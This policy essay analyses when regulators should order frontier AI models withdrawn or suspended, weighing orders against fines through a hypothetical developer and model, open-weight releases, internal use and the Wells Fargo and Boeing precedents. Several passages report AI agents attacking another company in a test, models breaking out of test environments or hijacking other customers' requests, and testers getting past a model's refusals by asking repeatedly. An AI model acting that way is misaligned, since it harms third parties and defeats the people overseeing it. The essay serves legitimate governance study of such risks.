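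Larkfield might not know who the final users are. If a software company builds a contract checker on L4 and sells it to law firms, Larkfield sees the software company's requests but has no list of the law firms. The software company has to choose a replacement and warn its customers. Some replacements will fail. For example, an older model may not be able to process contracts as long as those L4 could.

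The regulator could not inspect every product built on L4, but it could ask the cloud platforms for help. They bill customers for computing power, so they know how much each one rents, and a platform that sells access to L4 also knows who is using it. The two banks with copies in their own data centres are harder to check, and the regulator would probably have to rely on signed statements, as the FTC does with its deletion orders.

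### Open-weight models

If Larkfield had released L4 as an open-weight model, it could take down the download page within minutes, and Hugging Face could remove the copies from its site soon afterwards. But anyone who already had the files could keep running and sharing L4, even offline.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, regards a developer's loss of control over a model as permanent once its weights are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that developers can then no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA, which the company had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

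An open licence does not exempt the provider of a model with systemic risk from its duties under the AI Act. The Commission could therefore order Larkfield to recall an open L4, but Larkfield could not fully comply, and the Commission would struggle to fine it for that. The Commission would have a better case if it fined Larkfield for releasing L4 without the required assessment.

Cloud companies could still limit large-scale use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most large AI services ran on big computer clusters owned by cloud companies, which could help find a harmful service and shut it down. This might stop someone from offering an open L4 to millions of people, but it would not stop a gang with its own computers. Such a gang also needs less equipment as smaller models improve. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a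 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year.

Defenders also benefit when a model can't be withdrawn. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. No regulator could have cut off Hugging Face's access to the model during the attack.

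Governments have their best chance of controlling an open-weight model before its release. But The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing programme so far does not cover open models.

### Versions made by further training

Customers often train a model further on their own data to make it better at a particular task. If a customer's version of L4 runs on Larkfield's servers, Larkfield can switch it off together with the original. A downloaded copy that someone has modified can stay in use under a new name.

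A company can also train a small model on L4's answers. The small model has its own weights and works without L4, so cancelling L4's access keys doesn't disable it. An order that named only "L4" might not legally cover the small model, even if that model had learned the dangerous skill that prompted the order.

The AI Act makes it hard to know who should receive an order about a modified model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Most companies use far less, so they would not count as providers, and the Commission can issue orders under Article 93 only to providers.

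An effective order would have to list the versions it covered, so before writing one the Commission would need to know which versions of the developers' models were available in the EU. In September, it would not give journalists this information, according to Cornelißen. It may have known and preferred not to answer.

### Use inside the developer

Withdrawal stops a developer from supplying a model on a market, so Larkfield's engineers could keep using L4 to write code, test L5 and produce training data for it. They could also train L5 faster by using the servers that had handled European customers.

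This may be acceptable if the main danger is that L4 helps criminals, since few criminals would have access to it inside Larkfield. But if L4 tends to ignore instructions or break out of test environments, withdrawing it from customers leaves much of the danger in place. Developers often run models internally with fewer safeguards and give them access to valuable code and computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test, not working for customers.

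Lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act covers models in testing. The FRONTIER Act would settle the question in the United States by letting the Secretary of Commerce restrict development and internal use as well as sales. The order against Anthropic also applied inside the company, because it covered foreign employees, but Anthropic did not mention a ban on use by its American staff when it described the order.

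Regulators would find it difficult to check whether a developer had obeyed an order to stop using a model internally, because they could not open an account and try the model. They would need records of who had used it and which computers had run it, as well as employees willing to report violations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. Officials could use the summaries to decide where to look, but the requirement gives them no power to shut a model down.

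### What developers should prepare

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers decide in advance what evidence would trigger each measure for taking a frontier model out of service, who could order it and which customers needed a backup. In their example, a model hijacks other customers' requests while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down without waiting for permission. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the advice and stressed that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to know when to act.

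Some of this has since become normal practice. In its June statement, Anthropic said it monitored Fable 5 to detect and stop successful attacks quickly, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help it study ways around the safeguards. Anthropic could also disable two models without affecting the others, but it could not separate users by nationality.

A regulator can order a narrow restriction only if the developer can carry it out. The AI Office could ask Larkfield now whether it can cut off European customers, exempt hospitals, or disable unattended work while leaving the rest of L4 available. It could also ask for a short drill in which Larkfield disables a function for a few test accounts. Without this preparation, the regulator might have to choose in an emergency between a full shutdown and doing nothing.

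### What if users switch to another model?

Even a complete worldwide shutdown of L4 would not stop criminals from using other models. Open-weight models are the most worrying alternative, because no developer can ban the people who misuse them.

Between January and May 2026, open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in general ability, according to Epoch AI. The gap may be larger for hacking. AISI estimated it at four to seven months in 2026, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months that October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open model in its comparison.

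These estimates come from comparing an open model with older closed models. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When GLM-5.2 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks.

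L4 went on sale in autumn 2025. If the usual gap applied to it, open models had caught up by the summer of 2026, and withdrawing it in December would take little away from a skilled hacker. The open model would probably also be cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The open model's safeguards might also be weaker. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with AISI's short tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

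Open models can already do real damage. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

An order against a new model can achieve more. When the US government acted against Fable 5, the model was three days old and nobody could download an equivalent. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a comparison on a personal website, gave Fable 5 a score of 60 on an index of general ability and GLM-5.2 a 51. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

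A lasting shutdown of Fable 5 might have kept that level of ability away from most criminals for several months. However, AISI warns that its results do not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. An order against such a model would delay criminals' access for longer if open models took more time to catch up, and for less time if a rival company released an equally capable model with weak safeguards.

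Suppose criminals could carry out 15 serious attacks a month with a newly released L5 but only 10 with the best alternative. Withdrawing L5 worldwide would prevent five attacks a month, or 30 in total if an open model matched L5 after six months. If a rival's equally accessible model matched it after two months, the withdrawal would prevent 10. Withdrawing L5 from the EU alone might prevent almost none, because the criminals could still use it from outside the EU.

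These numbers are invented, but they show why timing matters. A withdrawal soon after launch prevents the most misuse, because few equivalent models are available, and costs the developer and its customers the least. If a regulator waits a year to complete its investigation, its order may be much more expensive and prevent much less misuse.

The delay is more useful if defenders use it to fix their systems. Some of them may need the withdrawn model to do this, since it may find weaknesses that older models miss. The US government partly allowed this when it let selected organisations return to Mythos 5 before the public could use Fable 5. A ban that locked out every security researcher would make the delay much less useful.

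Substitutes are less of a problem if the fault is specific to one model. If L4 often breaks out of its test environment and a rival's model does not, moving customers to the rival makes them safer. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that all models above a certain size or of a certain design might share a dangerous ability. In that case, an order against Larkfield alone would mostly send its customers to companies whose models have the same ability, and the regulator would have to act against all the companies.

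## Do these orders deter better than fines?

An order that stops a specialised AI developer from selling its main model in the EU can, within weeks, cost the company more than the largest possible fine. But the threat deters only if the developer expects the regulator to carry it out, and a regulator can impose a fine with much less harm to the public. For a large conglomerate that earns most of its money elsewhere, the fine is usually the bigger threat. Whatever the developer expects, an order can also stop a dangerous model from doing further harm.

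### Probability times size

The economic theory of punishment goes back largely to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. It assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. They are deterred by the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A 10% chance of losing €100 million and a 50% chance of losing €20 million both have an expected cost of €10 million.

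These two threats deter equally only if the company is indifferent to risk. The small chance of the large loss will deter a risk-averse company more, and the likelier, smaller loss will deter a risk-seeking one more. Frontier developers could be either. A start-up that has staked everything on one model may hardly care about a small chance of disaster, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public probably cares a lot.

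Becker compared punishments by converting them into money. For a prison sentence, he counted the prisoner's lost earnings and the value the prisoner placed on freedom. The main cost of an order to stop selling a model is the developer's lost profit.

### When the fine is too small

Fines deter poorly when a company can't pay enough. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear power station. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it would reject if it had to pay for all the harm, and spend too little on making it safe. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell, 1985) links the case for nonmonetary sanctions to situations in which the fine needed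 to deter someone exceeds their assets.

The AI Act caps fines far below what Anthropic could pay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, so a fine based on that year could not exceed about $138 million. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments by the end of June 2026, enough to pay the maximum fine more than 900 times.

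A small fine can still be enough, though, as long as it makes the breach unprofitable. It can be less than the harm the breach might cause. Shavell shows this by comparing two liability rules. Companies with few assets take too little care if they must pay for every accident they cause. But if taking proper care frees them from liability, they will often do so even when their assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

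A fine for skipping an assessment works like the rule that spares careful companies. Suppose the assessment would have delayed L4's unattended mode in Europe by eight weeks, so Larkfield gained about €31 million in revenue by skipping it. If Larkfield had been certain of a €120 million fine, it would have done the assessment, even though the cyberattack at issue might cost its victims €1 billion, more than Larkfield would ever have to pay.

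A fine fails to deter when obeying the law costs more than the fine. If Larkfield had to keep L4 out of Europe for six months to make it safe, it would give up €300 million. It would not do this just to avoid a €120 million fine.

A regulator can shut down a model even when its developer is nearly bankrupt, so an order can prevent harm that no fine could pay for. But the threat of an order, like the threat of a fine, deters a company only to the extent that it has something to lose, so a developer that will probably fail within the year has little reason to fear having its model withdrawn.

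### Why theory puts fines first

Most economists would prefer a fine to an order that costs the developer the same amount. Becker pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing, because the state receives what the offender pays. Most other punishments also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that a state that uses both fines and imprisonment should raise the fine as far as it can before adding any prison time. Shavell's later model in *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (1987) found that the state should design its sanctions so that it rarely has to impose the costly ones. If courts had perfect information, they would never impose them, because the threat would deter everyone who could be deterred.

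These models are mostly about prison, but the same reasoning applies to suspensions. If the Commission fines Larkfield €50 million, European taxpayers gain €50 million. If it instead suspends L4 for a month and Larkfield loses €50 million in revenue, nobody collects that money, and law firms and banks have to rebuild their software.

Some of Larkfield's lost sales go to its competitors, which makes the comparison somewhat less one-sided. If customers can switch to an equally good model in an afternoon, the suspension moves money from Larkfield to a rival and society loses little. The loss is much greater if customers have tuned their products to L4 or if no other model can do the work.

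If deterrence were the only aim, legislators should raise the 3% cap on fines before regulators suspend models. The Commission can't raise the cap itself, so it has to choose between a fine that may be too small and an order that also harms customers.

### Preventing harm without deterring anyone

Prison can also reduce crime by keeping offenders off the streets, which economists call incapacitation. Shavell (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, examined when this is worth the cost. In his model, people live for two periods and decide in each whether to commit a crime. Someone caught committing a crime in the first period can be imprisoned for both, which prevents a second crime.

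In his numerical example, an offender gains 10 from a crime that causes harm of 100. Each period in prison costs the prisoner 20 and the state 5.

| Chance of capture | Effect of the best available sentences |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Nobody commits a crime |
| 20% to just under 50% | The young obey the law, but the old do not |
| Below 20% | Nobody obeys the law, but prison still prevents second crimes |

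The old are harder to deter because the state can imprison them for only one period. If the chance of capture is below 20%, even the longest sentence deters nobody. But imprisoning a young offender for two periods costs 50 and prevents a second crime with a net harm of 90, so society gains 40 from each capture. If the crime caused harm of only 40, prison would prevent a net harm of 30 at a cost of 50, so the state should let the offender go.

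In this model, the chance of capture does not affect whether prison is worth its cost. If the police catch only one offender in twenty, imprisoning that one still yields a gain of 40. Deterrence, however, needs a high chance of capture, which may be expensive for the state to achieve. Shavell therefore concludes that imprisoning people to incapacitate them can make sense even if a larger police force could have deterred them.

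The same test can help a regulator decide whether to suspend L4. Suppose a month's suspension would cost Larkfield €25 million in profit and its customers another €15 million. If L4 creates a 5% chance each month of a cyberattack causing €1 billion in damage, the suspension prevents an expected €50 million of damage at a cost of €40 million. The regulator should order it even if the order does not change how other developers behave.

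However, if criminals could carry out three-fifths of these attacks with another model, the suspension would prevent only €20 million of expected harm and would not be worth its cost. Shavell mentions an older version of this objection from the economist Isaac Ehrlich, who argued that new car thieves may replace imprisoned ones because demand for stolen cars remains.

The prison comparison is also imperfect because the model assumes everyone knows what an offender will do after release. A regulator has to estimate what criminals will do with L4, and the outcome of the case depends on whether the monthly risk is 5% or 3%.

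### The European break-even point

How well an order deters depends on how much it would cost the developer as well as how likely it is. A simple calculation shows how long an order must last to cost a developer more than the largest fine for a single breach.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, this is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year. Call that turnover T. If the company is growing, its current yearly revenue is g times T. The order removes a share s of the current revenue, and a fraction m of the lost revenue would have been profit. The developer then loses g × s × m × T ÷ 365 each day. Dividing 0.03 × T by this daily loss gives:

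**days to break even = 10.95 ÷ (g × s × m)**

T cancels out, so the company's size does not matter in itself. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| Company | g | s | m | Days until the order costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised laboratory, no growth | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 55 |
| Same laboratory, five times last year's revenue | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 11 |
| Same growth, half of lost revenue is profit | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 22 |
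| Larkfield, L4 suspended in the EU | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 73 |
| Conglomerate | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1,095 |

Compared with fines, orders weigh more on specialised laboratories, because an order takes away the revenue from one model while the fine depends on the whole company's turnover. Suppose a conglomerate with a turnover of €60 billion sells a model like L4 and earns the same €600 million a year from it in the EU. A withdrawal would cost the conglomerate and Larkfield the same amount per day. But the conglomerate's maximum fine is €1.8 billion, 15 times Larkfield's, so a withdrawal would have to last three years to cost it as much. This assumes that the Commission counts the whole group's turnover and that the conglomerate has not built the model into its search engine or office software. If it has, s could be much higher than 0.01.

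Companies with a turnover below €500 million are an exception, because their maximum fine is €15 million, which is more than 3% of turnover. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, no growth and a fifth of its revenue at stake, an order would have to last about 274 days before the lost revenue equalled the maximum fine, compared with 55 days if the maximum were 3%.

The formula also uses the maximum fine, and the Commission may well impose less. If the fine were only €30 million, a suspension lasting more than 18 days would cost Larkfield more than the fine.

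### What Anthropic's figures add

Anthropic's application to list its shares lets us replace some of the assumptions with real numbers. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about 14.6 times its 2025 revenue.

The European share is less certain. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The EU is only part of that third, so a share of 0.2 is possible but may be too high.

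The profit margin is the hardest number to choose. Anthropic's operating margin in the second quarter was 8%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. But that figure is calculated after subtracting research, salaries and other costs that would continue during a suspension. Many of Anthropic's contracts for computing power also require payment even for computers it doesn't use. In *Anthropic’s S-1*, OnlyCFO calculated a gross margin of about 55.5% for the first half of 2026, even after counting half of all research spending as a cost of sales. A margin of about 0.5 is therefore more realistic for a short suspension.

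With these inputs, stopping all of Anthropic's European sales would cost it more than the maximum fine after about a week. It would take 15 days with a European share of 0.1, and about 47 days with a share of 0.2 and the 8% margin. The real loss could be smaller, because Anthropic is short of computing power and could use the idle machines to serve customers elsewhere.

However, these figures apply only to a fine imposed in 2026. The Act refers to the "preceding financial year", presumably the year before the Commission's decision. If Anthropic earns as much in the last quarter of 2026 as in the third, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and its maximum fine in 2027 will rise from $138 million to about $1.5 billion. If sales then stayed at the same level, a suspension would have to last about 80 days to cost more than the maximum fine, assuming a share of 0.2 and a margin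 of 0.5.

The maximum fine therefore lags a growing company's revenue by a year. This lag will also matter less as growth slows. Anthropic warned in its filing that it does not expect to keep growing at similar rates, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*.

### Orders that end when the developer complies

The formula gives the cost of an order that lasts a known number of days. But a developer can often end an order by doing what the regulator asks, which limits the cost.

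Suppose the Commission finds out about Larkfield's missing assessment and restricts L4's unattended mode until Larkfield has done it. The work takes eight weeks, so Larkfield loses about €31 million, roughly what it gained by launching the mode eight weeks too early. It ends up about where it would have been if it had obeyed the law, and it might never have been caught. Threatening only to restrict the mode would therefore give Larkfield little reason to do the assessment on time.

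Suspending the whole of L4 for eight weeks would cost Larkfield about €92 million, three times what it gained from the breach. That could deter Larkfield if it thought the chance of suspension was above one in three. But the Commission would have to justify stopping functions unrelated to the missing assessment.

Adding a fine to the restriction would be simpler. The restriction would take back what Larkfield gained, and the fine would leave it worse off than if it had obeyed.

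### A rare order against a likely fine

Suppose now that Larkfield sees a 40% chance that the Commission will discover the breach. If it does, Larkfield expects a restriction in every case, a maximum fine in 75% of cases and a one-year withdrawal in 7.5%. These figures are invented, and all lost revenue is counted as lost profit.

| Measure | Cost to Larkfield | Overall chance | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
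| One-year withdrawal | €600 million | 3% | €18 million |
| Maximum fine | €120 million | 30% | €36 million |
| Eight-week restriction | €31 million | 40% | €12 million |

The withdrawal is five times as large as the fine but only half as strong a deterrent. The fine by itself would stop Larkfield from skipping the assessment to gain €31 million, but neither the withdrawal nor the restriction would. For the withdrawal to be enough, Larkfield would have to put the chance of it at just over 5%, compared with about 26% for the fine. A risk-averse company would give the withdrawal more weight than the table does.

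A regulator could gain more by raising a developer's estimate of the chance of a withdrawal from 3% to 6% than by making the withdrawal twice as long. Either change would double the expected cost to the developer, but the longer withdrawal would also double the harm to customers whenever the regulator imposed it.

Deterrence here depends on how likely Larkfield's managers think an order is, and they have little evidence to judge by. Companies in banking and aviation can look at decades of past orders, but no AI developer has received an order under Article 93. The same public threat may persuade one company's managers that a recall is likely, while another's dismiss it.

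### Threats that a regulator would rather not carry out

If a larger penalty can make up for a lower probability of being punished, a regulator could save money by investigating very few cases and threatening enormous penalties. Wilde, in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, calls this result a conundrum that has plagued the literature since Becker. He also notes that the standard models assume the authorities commit in advance to imposing the threatened penalty, whatever it costs them at the time.

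Without such a commitment, a threat is credible only if, after a breach, the regulator would be better off carrying it out than backing down. The regulator can no longer prevent that breach, so it has to weigh the future harm it can stop, and the effect on other developers, against the disruption to customers and the risk of losing in court. It also has to consider whether a milder measure would be enough.

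Suppose a one-year withdrawal of L4 would prevent €100 million of expected harm and deter future breaches worth €50 million, but cost Larkfield's customers €300 million. A restriction on the unattended mode would prevent €80 million of harm, deter breaches worth €20 million and cost customers €40 million. A regulator that cares about the public will choose the restriction, because it would leave the public €60 million better off, while the withdrawal would leave it €150 million worse off. Larkfield's lawyers can predict this choice before the breach, so the threat of a withdrawal will not worry them much.

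The threat becomes even weaker if Larkfield submits a sound assessment, because there is then less harm to prevent and the regulator would be keeping L4 off the market only to deter other companies. That may still be worthwhile if the regulator expects to deal with the same few developers for many years, since backing down once would weaken every later threat.

Larkfield can also influence the regulator's decision whether to shut L4 down. As more hospitals and banks build on L4, a shutdown would cost Larkfield more, which should make the threat stronger. But it would also harm the public more, which makes the regulator less likely to carry it out. A developer could exploit this by signing up as many customers that provide essential services as possible before the regulator finishes its investigation.

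The threat of an order is most credible when the model is dangerous, because the regulator then has a good reason to act even if it doesn't care about deterring anyone. It is least credible for a late report or a missing document. Fines suit such breaches well, since the regulator can impose them without disrupting customers.

### Costs outside the formula

The break-even formula leaves out customers who never return. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Those five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each over those months, or 12 times the maximum fine based on 2025 turnover. If a suspension drove one of them away, the loss could be far greater than a loss calculated with the formula.

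Customers may also spread their work among several providers in case one model becomes unavailable. After its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models and would no longer rely on a single provider, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon was not responding to a safety order, but a bank that had lost L4 for two months might well make the same decision.

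Delay is especially expensive in this industry. In the third quarter of 2026, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from model versions it had released within the previous six months, according to a passage of its filing quoted by OnlyCFO. A 90-day suspension of a new model could use up half of the period in which the model earns most of its money. An order against a model that is already being replaced would do much less damage. A suspension probably hurts most a few months after launch, when customers have adopted the model but its successor is not yet ready.

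A sales ban that still allows internal use may slow the developer's next model less than a ban on both. The company would lose customer feedback and some research funding, but with $132 billion in reserve, Anthropic could pay for a lot of research without European sales.

Investors may react more strongly than customers. If an order reduced Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion by 1%, its owners would lose almost $10 billion on paper, 70 times the maximum fine based on 2025 turnover. There is no good evidence yet that an order would have this effect. Anthropic went ahead with its listing after the June shutdown, and a cloud analyst told Fortune that anyone investing in these companies faced regulatory risk anyway. Outside shareholders will also have limited power to make Anthropic's seven founders more cautious, because the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes after the listing.

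### The incentive to hide problems

A developer that expects to lose its model if it reports a fault has a reason not to report it. Suppose Larkfield's engineers discover that L4 can help criminals break into hospital networks. A suspension would cost €100 million, and Larkfield expects a 50% chance of one if it tells the AI Office. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the AI Office will find out anyway, suspend L4 and impose the maximum fine of €120 million.

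Reporting the fault has an expected cost of €50 million, and hiding it has an expected cost of €44 million. If Larkfield's managers care only about money, they will hide it.

A longer suspension would make this worse. If it cost €300 million, reporting the fault would have an expected cost of €150 million, and hiding it €84 million. A larger fine for concealment would have the opposite effect. With the original suspension and a fine of €240 million, hiding the fault would have an expected cost of €68 million, and Larkfield would do better to report it. However, the AI Act sets no higher maximum fine for concealment.

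The other remedy is to be more lenient with companies that report themselves. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) has a section on self-reporting. A regulator can easily reduce or waive a fine, but it is much harder to be lenient about a preventive order, because L4 is just as dangerous to hospitals whether or not Larkfield was honest about it. The regulator can, however, promise to use the narrowest order that removes the danger. If that lowered the chance of a full suspension after a report to 30%, reporting would cost an expected €30 million plus the cost of the narrower order, and would pay as long as the narrower order cost less than €14 million.

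A company can also avoid learning about faults by not looking for them. Larkfield's managers might cancel a test that could reveal a serious fault, or ask the engineers to report the results only by telephone. This would be hard to prove and would leave Larkfield knowing less about its model. Regulators can counter it by requiring particular tests, sending in their own testers and protecting employees who speak up. These measures raise the chance of discovery. In the original example, Larkfield would start to report the fault once that chance reached about 23%.

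## What happened when other industries faced such orders?

Wells Fargo and Boeing lost many times more under orders restricting their business than they paid in fines. Both took years to satisfy their regulators, and each got into serious trouble again during that time. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction that the US Supreme Court later overturned. Research on corporate crime suggests that inspections combined with penalties work better than penalties alone, although the evidence is weak.

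### The limit on Wells Fargo's growth

Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo spent years opening accounts that customers had not asked for, to meet the bank's unrealistic sales targets. In September 2016, two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney fined the bank $185 million, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank’s Growth*. More scandals then came to light, including in car loans and mortgages.

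On 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered Wells Fargo not to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) explains that the bank could continue its existing business, including taking deposits and making loans. Every director had to sign the order, and the bank was to replace four of them by the end of the year.

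To have the limit lifted, Wells Fargo had to write and carry out plans to strengthen board oversight and improve risk control, and pass a review by outside experts. The experts had to be acceptable to the Federal Reserve, according to Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, and the first review was due by 30 September 2018.

Wells Fargo executives expected to satisfy the Federal Reserve's order within about a year, but it took more than seven. Levitt describes in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* how the bank kept finding new faults. In one branch, a manager looking into a customer's complaint opened a closet and found a pile of unopened deposit bags. The bank had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps. It hired thousands of people to oversee risks, and an internal panel scored each repair out of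 100 and sent back the poor ones. The bank and the Federal Reserve spent months working out what "adopt and implement" meant in the order.

The Federal Reserve lifted the limit on 3 June 2025, after doing its own check of the bank's work and reading the outside review. It kept the rest of the order in force until 5 March 2026. By then, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bank had completed a second outside review and shown that its improvements were effective.

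### What the limit cost, and whom

Bloomberg estimated in early 2025 that the limit had cost Wells Fargo roughly $36 billion in profit. Levitt explains that this is the extra profit the bank would have earned, at its own profit margins, if it had grown in line with its main competitors. A later Bloomberg estimate, quoted in The Daily Upside's *Unshackled Wells Fargo Fights to Regain Momentum Lost in Penalty Box*, was $39 billion. The fines came to about $4.9 billion, less than a seventh of the lower estimate. They included the $185 million, $3 billion paid in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations into the unauthorised accounts, and a $1.7 billion penalty in 2022 for other abuses.

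Both estimates assume that Wells Fargo would otherwise have kept pace with its rivals, which is uncertain for a bank that had just lost the trust of many customers. The limit also did not always restrict the bank's growth. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* reports that, after more than five years under the limit, chief executive Charlie Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time because of trends in deposits and loan demand.

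The estimated cost also built up slowly. In 2020, two and a half years into the limit, Bloomberg put the lost profit at only $4 billion, Banking Dive reported. Bloomberg compared Wells Fargo with the industry average, so the figures are not fully comparable, but most of the loss seems to have come later, especially once inflation rose. The bank's share price is an even less reliable guide to the cost. Wells Fargo lost over $200 billion in market value between the order and the summer of 2020, but much of that came during the pandemic, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*.

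The limit also affected Wells Fargo's customers. *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order* reports that the bank pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in the first quarter of 2018 to stay under the limit. The bank tried to protect households, and Scharf told a conference that the corporate and investment bank had borne the burden instead, according to IFR. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, estimated with a co-author that the limit caused Wells Fargo to lose deposits equal to 2.2% of all American bank deposits. Muccigrosso (2025), in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*, quotes him as saying that many of these deposits went to regional banks. Most large depositors could therefore take their money elsewhere.

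Small businesses had less time to switch banks in April 2020, when the US government offered emergency loans through them. Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of these loans before reaching the Federal Reserve's limit on its size. The Federal Reserve agreed to stop counting the loans towards the limit, but the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, when Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million. A regulator that restricts an important company may need a way to make exceptions quickly.

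### Did Wells Fargo behave better?

The Federal Reserve's decision to end the order is the best evidence that Wells Fargo improved. Regulators had also closed 12 of 14 formal orders against the bank by April 2025, according to Inman's *Regulators Expected To Remove Lid On Wells Fargo's Growth* (2025).

But nearly five years into the limit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, found violations affecting over 16 million accounts. Wells Fargo had wrongly repossessed cars, denied mortgage changes to qualified borrowers, and charged surprise overdraft fees. Some of this conduct began before 2018, so the findings do not prove that the limit failed. The bureau's director nevertheless called the bank a "repeat offender". In 2024, Wells Fargo reached an agreement with another regulator over weak controls against money laundering.

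The limit probably kept Wells Fargo's managers working on repairs that they would have been tempted to postpone if the bank had been able to grow. This cannot be tested, because the bank also had new directors, two new chief executives, several more fines and constant attention from Congress, and there is no comparable bank to measure it against.

The effect on other banks is just as unclear. When Citigroup's chief executive gave a vague answer about whether her bank was under a secret limit, its shares fell 5% before she could deny it, so investors clearly feared the measure. But in October 2024 a federal regulator capped the assets of TD Bank's US retail business at $434 billion after money laundering investigations. TD admitted to failings from 2014 to 2023, including more than five years after the Wells Fargo cap.

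### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, followed two days later.

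The FAA could have acted sooner. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Fines had achieved little before this. In 2015, Boeing paid $12 million to settle several FAA cases and promised to improve how it managed safety and quality. In 2021, it paid another $5.4 million for not keeping those promises.

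The FAA ended its 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. Boeing had to change MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could not keep pushing the nose down. It also had to reroute some wiring and revise the instructions for pilots. Airlines had to install the changes, train their pilots in simulators and make a test flight with each grounded aircraft. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX.

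In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it about $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines. A year later, it settled a criminal fraud charge for $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a fine. The estimated cost of the grounding was about 76 times the fine.

The FAA's order accounts for only part of the $18.6 billion. Many other countries had grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and after two crashes many passengers would have refused to board it. Boeing would have owed airlines compensation for a dangerous aircraft even without the order. Its later losses are even harder to attribute, because the pandemic stopped most air travel in the spring of 2020.

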